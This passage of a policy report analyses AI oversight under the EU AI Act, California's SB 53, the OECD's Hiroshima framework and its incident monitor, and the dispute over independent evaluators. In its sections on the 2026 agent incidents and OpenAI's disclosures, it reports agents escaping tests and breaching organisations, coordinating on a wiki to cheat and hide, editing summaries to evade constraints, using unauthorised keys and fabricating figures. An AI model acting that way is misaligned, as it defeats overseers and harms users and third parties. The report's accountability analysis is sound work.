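| Zhipu AI | Not listed | No | Ineligible |

Mistral has delivered neither of the voluntary documents, but it has now committed to give the AI Office a framework for any model with systemic risk. Outsiders can't tell whether it has submitted one, since the Code does not always require publication.

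Meta's absence also matters less here than in the Hiroshima database, because the AI Office can demand documents from Meta under the Act. Chinese developers have the same duties if they put models on the EU market, although collecting a fine from a company with no European business would be difficult.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The enforcement powers form a kind of ladder, which *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* sets out by article:

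- Article 91: demand documents and information.
- Article 92: evaluate a model, or have independent experts evaluate it, with access to the model itself.
- Article 93: require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Article 101: impose fines.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. A provider with an annual turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. For one with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum would be €15 million, or 30% of its turnover.

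The newsletter gives the same 3% limit on the penalty for ignoring an information request, while Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives 1% or €7.5 million. The newsletter appears to be right, because Article 101 sets a single limit for all the breaches it lists, including refusing to provide information or access to a model.

A case can also end without a fine. Lawfare describes a procedure in which a provider offers to address a systemic risk and the Commission makes that offer legally binding. This could be valuable for the promises in companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI have both weakened such promises, as they were free to do, but a company that weakened a promise the Commission had made binding would be breaking the law.

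The AI Office has the power to evaluate models, which no voluntary scheme has. This allows verification in the strict sense, because the Office could rerun a developer's cyber test and compare the score with the model report. To do this well, it needs staff who can run such tests. In July 2025 the chairs of the safety chapter wanted the Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and warned that it would lose the best candidates under the usual recruitment rules. They also assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk rules, but warned that the 10²⁵ threshold may soon cover hundreds of models if it stays the same.

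The European Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, and can consult a panel of 60 independent experts. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a secure channel for whistleblowers. An engineer who knew that her company had skipped a safety test could report it through this channel, whereas the Hiroshima framework does not provide one.

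### How the Commission has used its powers

On its help pages for the Act, the European Commission calls technical dialogues with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. It held such dialogues throughout the first year, when it had no other option.

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be wrong because journalists were already writing about the requests on 26 August.

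The EU sent AI companies two sets of questions. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect these models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Many of them had not published a training-data summary or had not responded to informal inquiries. The recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

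News reports and law firms described the requests as legally binding, though Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that companies have a legal duty to answer, but that the Commission must send a second request before it can fine a company for silence. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer without a second request.

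Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in November that all the companies had replied to the safety questions. On 6 November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which ones occurred in Europe, which models caused them, and what the companies changed afterwards.

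The Commission was asking these basic questions even though it already had a mandatory reporting system. Both companies had filed incident reports, but Virkkunen said the reports did not give her the full picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A company cannot report an event it has not noticed, though the threat of a penalty may persuade it to look harder.

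The escapes also exposed a legal weakness in the Act, which mainly concerns models on the EU market. Some lawyers argue that it doesn't cover a model still in testing. A Commission official told journalists that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad reading will lead to legal disputes. If a court rejected that reading, the AI Office would lose authority over models during testing, when developers know least about them.

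In her November remarks, Virkkunen still described a formal investigation as a possible next step. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test models itself, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September. Until it uses them, it depends largely on what companies tell it. Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers criticised this dependence in an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about test results and computing power, and to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

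### Missing summaries of training data

The training-data summary is a good test of whether a legal duty produces reports, because it must be public. The Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train each general-purpose model, on a template from the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the template covers public and private datasets, data collected from websites, user data and synthetic data (data generated by other AI models). Copyright holders can use the summary to find out whether a company may have trained on their work.

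The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looked for these summaries and graded them against the text of the Act and the Commission's explanatory notice, using a method from a peer-reviewed conference paper of June 2026. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published five days after enforcement began, reports that the lab found 39 summaries but evaluated 38, not the 39 given in the title. The lab thought another 20 models should have had a summary, not counting older models with a deadline in 2027.

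Most summaries received a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The researchers found these problems:

- Most providers wrote that they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version, so nobody could look up the pages it contained.
- No provider named the specific websites from which it had collected data itself.
- Google covered whole families of models in one document, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries that revealed differences between related models.
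- OpenAI had a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for its sister model GPT-5.6 Sol.
- MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary the researchers could find.

Some summaries were so hard to find that the researchers came across them only by accident. This also makes the count of 20 less certain, since they may have missed a summary that exists. They call the analysis preliminary, and part of it depends on how they read the law. For example, if Sol is only a variant of Luna, OpenAI may not owe a separate summary for Sol. Hugging Face, one of two providers that responded to an earlier round, had already pointed out other possible readings of the template, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Updates from Providers!* (2026).

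Many companies had done little or nothing a year after the law took effect, even if several of the 20 turn out not to be missing. A legal duty alone evidently does not produce good reports. But the researchers also noticed that many more providers had published summaries as enforcement began, which suggests that the threat of a fine worked better than the duty alone. The Commission then questioned companies that had published nothing, whereas the OECD has not visibly pursued expired Hiroshima reports.

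### California, New York and Illinois

American states have passed narrower laws. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies its strictest rules to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish any material change to it, with reasons, within 30 days. With each new frontier model, they must publish a transparency report that includes a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks.

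The developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. These summaries cover the period before a model reaches customers, and how far the EU rules apply to that period is disputed. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million.

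SB 53 turns some of the Seoul promises into law. A developer still writes its own framework and can weaken it, but failing to follow a published framework is a violation. This makes a vague framework legally safer than a precise one, as do the Hiroshima rules on delisting.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it shares much of its content with California's SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates a frontier AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois' SB 315 adds audits, which would go beyond the self-reporting that SB 53 mostly relies on.

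The federal government may yet override these laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so pre-emption would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. That probably makes Congress less likely to pre-empt state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

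### One incident under three schemes

Suppose a Californian developer is testing an AI agent when the agent breaks out of the test environment and copies customer records from a shipping company in Rotterdam. Nobody is hurt. The developer, which has signed the EU Code and reports under the Hiroshima framework, finds out on 1 March.

This is a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code, and the developer should send the AI Office an initial report by 6 March. The developer could argue that the model was still in testing, but under the Commission's interpretation, the Act applies because the incident affected a Dutch company.

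In California, the developer may not have to report. SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", and most of the definition requires death, bodily injury or a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage). The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer might have to report by 16 March if the agent hid its activity from the monitoring software, but probably not if it simply found an open connection.

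The Hiroshima framework does not require the developer to file a report in March. Its next annual report will describe how it handles incidents in general, and the developer can answer every question without mentioning the Rotterdam break-in. The OECD could ask for a complementary submission, but only after learning of the break-in from someone else.

| | Hiroshima framework | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
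| Who receives the report | The OECD, and through it the public | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline for an incident | None | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Is the Rotterdam case covered? | No | Yes, on the Commission's reading | Only if the agent's deception meets the definition |
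| What the public learns | Whatever the company chooses to write | Usually nothing from the incident report | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | Loss of the brand | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

### Does a Hiroshima report help with EU compliance?

The OECD has promoted version 2.0 of the Hiroshima framework as compatible with EU rules. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026), an article on the OECD's AI blog, makes the most detailed case for this. It cites a comparison by CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, which found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 concern matters that the AI Act or the Code of Practice also covers. Of those questions, 58% aligned strongly or partially with the EU requirements.

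Together, these figures mean that about 46% of all the questions align at least partly with EU rules. That is a respectable overlap, though well below 80%, and a "partial" match could include a question about outside testing that a company answers by ticking a box. The comparison shows how much of the OECD's Hiroshima form a company can fill in with its EU paperwork. It doesn't show how much of that paperwork a Hiroshima report would cover, which must be far less, since the form has no field for items such as five random outputs from a bioweapons test.

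Ségerie and Salter mostly make the easier claim, that a company can use the evidence it prepared for the AI Act as a basis for its Hiroshima report. They also write that the framework complements EU regulation without replacing it. This seems right, and reusing the evidence would save a signatory some work. The blog carries a notice that the opinions are the authors' own and not necessarily the OECD's. The OECD doesn't certify that listed companies follow even the Hiroshima Code, so a listing can hardly show that a company complies with EU law.

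Reusing EU material could still improve the public reports. A developer that has already described each safeguard and its limitations for the AI Office could publish a version of that text in its Hiroshima report, where governments and customers outside the EU could read it. Its lawyers would remove the most sensitive results first, but these readers would still learn more from an edited account of real tests than from a statement that the company takes testing seriously.

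## AI incident reporting and the agent incidents of 2026

A company can describe in its Hiroshima report how it prepares for accidents without mentioning any it has had. Incident reporting covers the accidents themselves, and the OECD has two tools for it. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (the Monitor) is a public website that gathers events from the news. The common reporting framework of 2025 is a standard set of questions for anyone who wants to report an event directly.

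Both tools use the same definitions. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

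An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. For example, it is an incident if an agent copies a hospital's patient records, but a hazard if the agent reaches the hospital's server and someone stops it before it copies any records.

### How the Monitor finds incidents

The Monitor starts from Event Registry, a commercial-style news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into "events". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out what happens next:

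1. The Monitor's software retrieves events with AI-related tags, such as "generative AI" or "self-driving car". There are about 1,000 a day.
2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem to have nothing to do with incidents or hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The same two models classify the individual articles. If two of the three articles about an "incident" describe only a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
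4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and labels the type of harm, its severity, the country and the people affected. It works from three articles, each from a different outlet, and the software favours outlets that rank highly in their own country.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belongs with the new event.

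The software runs every day on events that are one to four days old, which gives newspapers time to cover them.

*OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a July entry from the OECD, includes an AI-generated note classifying the event as an incident because the source article "explicitly states" that the model deleted users' files and databases without consent. The classification therefore rests on a journalist's description. Nobody at the OECD asked OpenAI or the users whether the files were gone, and the OECD warns on its methodology page that it does not verify the articles' claims.

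OpenAI's models also help decide whether a failure of an OpenAI model counts as an incident. There is no sign that this has skewed the results, but the OECD could easily check by running a sample through another company's models.

### Why more coverage need not mean more harm

OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann told a summit in India in February 2026 that the media had reported an average of 92 AI incidents and hazards a month in 2022 and 324 a month in 2025 (transcript in Digital Watch, *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*, 2026).

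Suppose AI systems caused 1,000 harmful or risky events every month in both 2022 and 2025. If journalists covered 9% of them in 2022 and 32% in 2025, the Monitor would show almost exactly this rise without any increase in harm. Newspapers have paid far more attention to AI since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. AI use has grown as well, so there probably are more incidents, but the Monitor's figures can't separate an increase in incidents from an increase in coverage. The figures could also understate a rise in harm if editors stop covering a common kind of fraud because readers have heard about it before.

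The OECD's counting method also distorts the figures. Until November 2024 it used older machine-learning techniques to identify incidents, and it has been relabelling the earlier entries with the new method. Comparing 2022 with 2025 is fair only if all the 2022 entries have been relabelled. The OECD also notes that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to be counted as a separate event, so a scandal that produces new revelations over several months can appear several times.

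Even the daily total is uncertain. The OECD's methodology page gives an average of around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. Cormann's figure for 2025 works out at about 11 a day. The difference of 20 a day between the page's two figures is more than twice the increase since 2022, which was about 8 a day.

The Monitor's data are more useful for showing which subjects attract attention. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the entries into 14 themes and finds that some themes' shares of the coverage fall over time. A theme's share can fall because another theme has become more newsworthy, so a government that set its priorities by these shares would be adopting the news media's priorities. An article from the AI Incident Database, a separate collection in which people review each case before adding it, lists political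 bias, conflicts of interest and readers' interests among the influences on those priorities.

The Monitor's most serious limitation is that it misses events no journalist has covered. A person who loses her savings to a voice-cloning scam can call a newspaper, but an agent that misbehaves during a test inside a frontier developer may have no victim, and the only witnesses are employees who have signed confidentiality agreements. The OECD acknowledges that the Monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents, and plans to add court rulings and regulatory decisions. Those would improve the record, but they usually arrive long after the event.

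### The common reporting framework

Direct reports could fill part of this gap, and the OECD's common reporting framework sets out what they should contain. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) began with 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal on product recalls, the Monitor and the AI Incident Database. They kept the ten criteria that at least three of the sources shared and added 19 that they considered essential, making 29 in total.

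Seven of the 29 are mandatory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system relates to it, for example as a direct cause or a contributing factor
- who is submitting the report, and that person's connection to the incident
- supporting material
- severity, on a scale from "hazard" to "disaster"
- the type of harm

The other 22 are optional. They include the country, the number of people affected, how much autonomy the system had, whether several AI systems interacted, and what anyone did to stop the harm. The name of the AI system and the organisation that developed or deployed it are optional too.

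An incident report can be complete without naming the system's developer, because the OECD wants anyone to be able to report. If a bank's software rejects a loan application, for example, the applicant may not know which company built the software. A government that wants reports from developers can ask for more, since Perset and colleagues expect authorities to make further criteria mandatory where they need them.

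The form's treatment of dates is harder to defend. Its only date field is optional and records the first known occurrence. It has no fields for when the developer found out, told the people affected or told a government. An authority could receive a completed form and be unable to tell whether the company had reported within a day of discovering the incident or half a year later. Legal deadlines such as those in the EU Code run from when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a regulator that adopted the common form would have to add a field for that date.

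The framework also has no open channel for submitting reports yet. Perset and colleagues expected people to submit them through the Monitor, but the OECD still describes this process as being in development. National authorities can use the questions in their own systems, and the OECD encourages them to test the framework. The framework standardises the contents of a report but doesn't specify who has to send one or to whom, which are the contested matters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that the literature generally supports incident reporting, but that the proposed systems differ in their design and goals, and sometimes conflict.

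### How the agent incidents came to light

In 2026, agents from several frontier developers acted outside their tests. These incidents show roughly how fast such news spreads and who spreads it.

The best-known case is the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's models compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems during internal cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's separate technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

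Anthropic itself disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as far back as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

The third case involved DseWiki, a German website for programmers that anyone can edit. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Starting in May, OpenAI's agents filled it with messages to one another, including tips on cheating at tasks and hiding their behaviour. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found the messages in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. They published their findings on 4 September.

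Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed AI breakout* reports, citing two unnamed people, that OpenAI officials had known about the hijacking for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

The table adds two smaller cases, which OpenAI revealed on 16 September. Where only the month of an event is public, the table gives the delay as a range.

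| Incident | Began | Developer knew | Public learned | First public source | Delay from start to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | 5 days |
| Claude models breach three organisations | April 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic | 91–120 days |
| OpenAI agents take over DseWiki | May 2026 | Weeks before 4 September | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters | 96–126 days |
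| OpenAI agents put local files on the public internet | April 2026 | By 16 September | 16 September | OpenAI | 139–168 days |
| Earliest of OpenAI's six published cases | October 2025 | By 16 September 2026 | 16 September 2026 | OpenAI | 320–350 days |

The Hugging Face breach became public within days because the victim was a technology company that noticed the intrusion and chose to disclose it. A DseWiki moderator saw the agents' activity long before the public did and began deleting their pages in June, but he had no obvious way of knowing whose agents they were. Outside researchers later used the edit history and server logs to connect the messages to OpenAI.

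These delays reflect two different failures. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to work out that its agents were responsible, which is a failure of detection. A reporting rule could have sped up that report only by giving OpenAI a reason to watch its agents more closely. OpenAI knew about the DseWiki episode but decided not to publish it. A reporting duty could have changed that decision if it covered the episode.

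It is doubtful whether existing duties required OpenAI to report the wiki incident. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, OpenAI said the wiki activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* takes that argument seriously, because a dormant website full of agents' messages does not fit cleanly into any category of serious incident in the EU Code. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agents' attempts to tamper with the site amounted to a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed. If Olejnik is right, the cybersecurity category might apply, but a company could still have reasonably argued that it did not have to report the incident.

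The episode fits more easily into the OECD's definitions. It could count as harm to property, since the agents disrupted someone else's website. It could at least count as a hazard, since agents that coordinate to avoid detection could plausibly do something worse, but no one has to report a hazard to the OECD.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, like OpenAI, reported incidents months after they happened. OpenAI has also acknowledged some incidents only after others made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages.

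### Did any international channel know first?

The Monitor could not have been the first to report the DseWiki episode, because it lists incidents only after a news article covers them. It could have listed the episode in September at the earliest, more than three months after the agents began posting. The Hiroshima framework has no procedure for reporting individual incidents.

The EU's AI Office is the only plausible candidate. LB.ua's *Агенти OpenAI захопили німецький вікіфорум і тижнями приховували цей інцидент* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports second-hand from Euronews that the European Commission had received an official report from OpenAI and opened an investigation. The article does not say when the report arrived, so the Commission could have known before the public, if OpenAI filed it in August, or learned from the newspapers, if OpenAI filed it on 5 September. "Investigation"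 also seems too strong, since the Commission had still not opened a formal one in November.

Virkkunen acknowledged that the Commission learned of at least some cases from the press. Even if the AI Office did receive a report of another case before the press covered it, a Japanese or Canadian official would not have seen the report unless the Commission passed it on.

The first public disclosure of each of the five incidents came from a hacked company, a group of independent researchers or the developers themselves. There is no evidence that an international body had told the public or another government about any of them before then. This is partly because no such body had been given the job, but a secretariat would also have struggled to do what the Nightingale researchers did. They searched the open internet without asking permission, and they published an accusation against a named company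 without having to clear it with that company's government first.

### OpenAI's framework for disclosing misalignment

OpenAI promised clearer rules the day after the Nightingale report and published them eleven days later in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The framework covers misalignment, a term OpenAI uses broadly for behaviour that goes against a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits.

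The triggers are wider than those in most incident schemes. OpenAI says it will report unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems, among other things. Reuters reports that an event doesn't need to have harmed anyone or be part of a pattern, and that it can occur at any stage from development and testing to public use. These criteria would cover events like the DseWiki episode, which OpenAI had left undisclosed partly because it was not a security incident. They would also cover many events that fall outside the OECD's definitions because no harm was plausible.

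Any employee can flag a case. OpenAI's safety and alignment staff then establish what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and they decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

- Cases that are ready for disclosure, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
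- Cases that need a minor investigation, which it aims to publish within 12 business days.
- Cases that need a large investigation, perhaps because OpenAI has to notify another company. These have no fixed timetable.

The first two targets are quick by the standards of 2026. If OpenAI had noticed the April file-sharing case at once and met the longer of the two, the public would have known about the case by mid-May instead of September.

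The third track is the weak point because it would have set no deadline for the worst incident of the year, the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said the breach would have gone there, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). OpenAI needs time to investigate a complicated breach, and publishing too early could expose a victim that has not yet repaired its systems. But it could publish a short notice first and the details later. Signatories of the EU Code must follow the same order in their confidential reports to the AI Office.

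OpenAI released six reports with the framework. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* summarises them:

- An unreleased model edited the summaries it used to continue its own work, so as to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of this editing.
- GPT-5.6 Sol altered summaries during training to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from users.
- A model looking for a company's earnings used access keys that it had found online without authorisation. When it still couldn't get the figures, it invented them.
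- A model calculated an answer about the sizes of lakes, and when the user asked for a source, it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that.
- Several models used a software repository as a message board.
- Agents that were supposed to use only local files shared them through a public file-hosting website.

These disclosures are useful. For example, businesses that use agents for research can learn from the invented earnings figures that an agent's citations may be misleading. None of the six incidents had serious consequences, which also makes them easy to publish.

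The reports do not give the rate of such incidents. OpenAI found 27 edited summaries, but a researcher can't tell how common such edits are without knowing whether it searched a thousand summaries or ten million. OpenAI warned that the cases do not show how common misalignment is. According to The Standard, it also said that the six cases were not a full account of those known and did not reflect the full range of severity. OpenAI therefore knows of other cases, some of them presumably worse, but readers do not know how many.

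OpenAI described the six cases as behaviour it had observed in the last six months, but The Standard reports that the earliest was from October 2025, eleven months before publication. OpenAI may have noticed that case long after it happened. If so, including both dates in the report would explain the discrepancy, as it would in the OECD's form.

Only OpenAI employees decide what to publish. They may be conscientious, and an engineer who flags a case now at least has a procedure to point to. But if the company decides against publishing a case, nobody outside it will know that there was a decision. OpenAI could reduce this problem without revealing anything sensitive by publishing how many cases employees flagged each quarter and how many it disclosed, rejected or was still investigating. Readers could then ask, for example, why only three of 200 flagged cases led to reports.

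OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and that it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. Until then, the framework is a promise that OpenAI can change. If OpenAI described the framework in a Hiroshima report and then ignored it, the OECD could in theory delist the company for contradicting its report.

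### The dispute over evaluators' reports

If a developer's own staff decide which incidents to disclose, outside evaluators with access to its systems could check those decisions. In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said that such evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that evaluators should have "editorial independence". At the end of the month, both companies signed a one-page White House accord that included independent evaluation but did not say how the evaluation should work.

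Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), published on 13 October, reports that the companies took a more restrictive position in private negotiations. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that an evaluator working inside one of them could carry its secrets to a competitor. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

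Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that known evaluators controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but confirmed that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to remove confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

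Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information confidential. A report on a model's knowledge of biological weapons could help someone build one, and an evaluator who learns how a company trains its models has information that is very valuable to its competitors. But the same facts can matter for safety. For example, the amount of computing power used to train a model is a trade secret, but it also helps outsiders judge whether the safety tests were adequate for a model of that size. If the developer alone decides what counts as confidential, it can remove an embarrassing finding for commercial reasons.

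Letting a developer redact an evaluator's report is still much less harmful than requiring the developer's approval to publish it. A developer that can withhold approval can block the report, and readers may never learn that it existed. If the developer can only redact, the report is published and readers can see that something is missing, at least if the evaluator is allowed to say so.

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how a developer can influence a report without having a veto. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the work took six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report, and the two organisations edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response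 to the company's comments.

METR and Redwood said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also admitted, as evaluators rarely do, that they had worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had influenced their judgment in drafting, editing and redacting it. An evaluator that depends on a company's permission for future access has a reason to soften its criticism, even if the company makes no threats.

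By then, more than 200 researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, had signed an open letter from evaluators that demanded independent control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced new arrangements in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers:

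| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, which works on biosecurity |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees have company computers and office space at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents and practices. METR may question the redactions in public as long as it does not reveal the removed text.

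METR's terms come close to what Amodei had promised. They also go well beyond Anthropic's written safety policy, since none of the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 included a promise to let evaluators publish without interference. But SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish, and this is a subject where independent findings matter most. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the review. There are good reasons for caution, though narrow redactions could address most of them.

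Anthropic also chose the evaluators and assigned each to a tier, and it can presumably change those decisions. It says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, which removes one conflict of interest, but they still depend on the company for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". A regulator with a legal right to appoint the evaluator could remove most of that pressure, since the developer could not punish a critical report by choosing someone else next time. The European Commission has this power for models on the EU market, but no international body does.

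## What OECD members pay for, from AI policy tracking to anti-bribery reviews

An international body that appointed its own evaluators would need money to pay them and permission from governments to publish their findings. The OECD has some experience of both. Its members fund staff who track national AI policies, and since 1999 members have also examined one another's anti-bribery laws, in reviews far tougher than anything the OECD does on AI.

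### Who pays for the OECD

The OECD has two budgets. All 38 members pay into Part I, the core budget. Part II covers programmes that interest only some members, and the participating governments agree on how to divide the cost. According to the OECD's *Member countries budget contributions*, Part I was €229.9 million in 2024 and Part II was €122.1 million.

Members split one portion of Part I equally and the rest according to the size of their economies. The table gives the 2023 shares of the G7 countries and of Iceland, which paid the least. The amounts are approximate because they are the 2023 shares applied to the 2024 budget.

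| Member | Share of Part I | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18.3% | €42 million |
| Japan | 8.5% | €20 million |
| Germany | 7.6% | €17 million |
| United Kingdom | 5.5% | €13 million |
| France | 5.1% | €12 million |
| Italy | 3.9% | €9 million |
| Canada | 3.8% | €9 million |
| Iceland | 0.6% | €1 million |

The G7 countries, which asked the OECD for the Hiroshima framework, pay just over half of Part I of the organisation's budget. The United States pays more than the 17 smallest contributors combined. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all based there, so most of the companies examined under a tougher scheme for frontier developers would come from the country that pays the most for the Secretariat.

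The OECD also receives voluntary contributions. In 2019 these were equivalent to about half of its €386 million budget and came mainly from public bodies in member countries, according to the OECD's *Secretary-General’s Report to Ministers 2019* (2019).

A monitoring scheme is most secure when it is funded through Part I. A government that dislikes a Part I programme can argue against it when members set the budget, but can't easily withhold money from it, because each government contributes to Part I as a whole. Part II is less secure because a government can decline to join a programme. A voluntary grant is the least secure, since the donor may not renew it. Staff who depend on one donor also have a reason not to annoy that donor.

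The OECD's budget summary has no separate figure for AI, so it does not show what the Hiroshima framework costs or which governments pay for it. The framework is probably cheap to run, because companies write the reports at their own expense and the Secretariat does not judge the answers. To judge them, it would need staff who understand safety tests, and frontier developers want to hire the same people.

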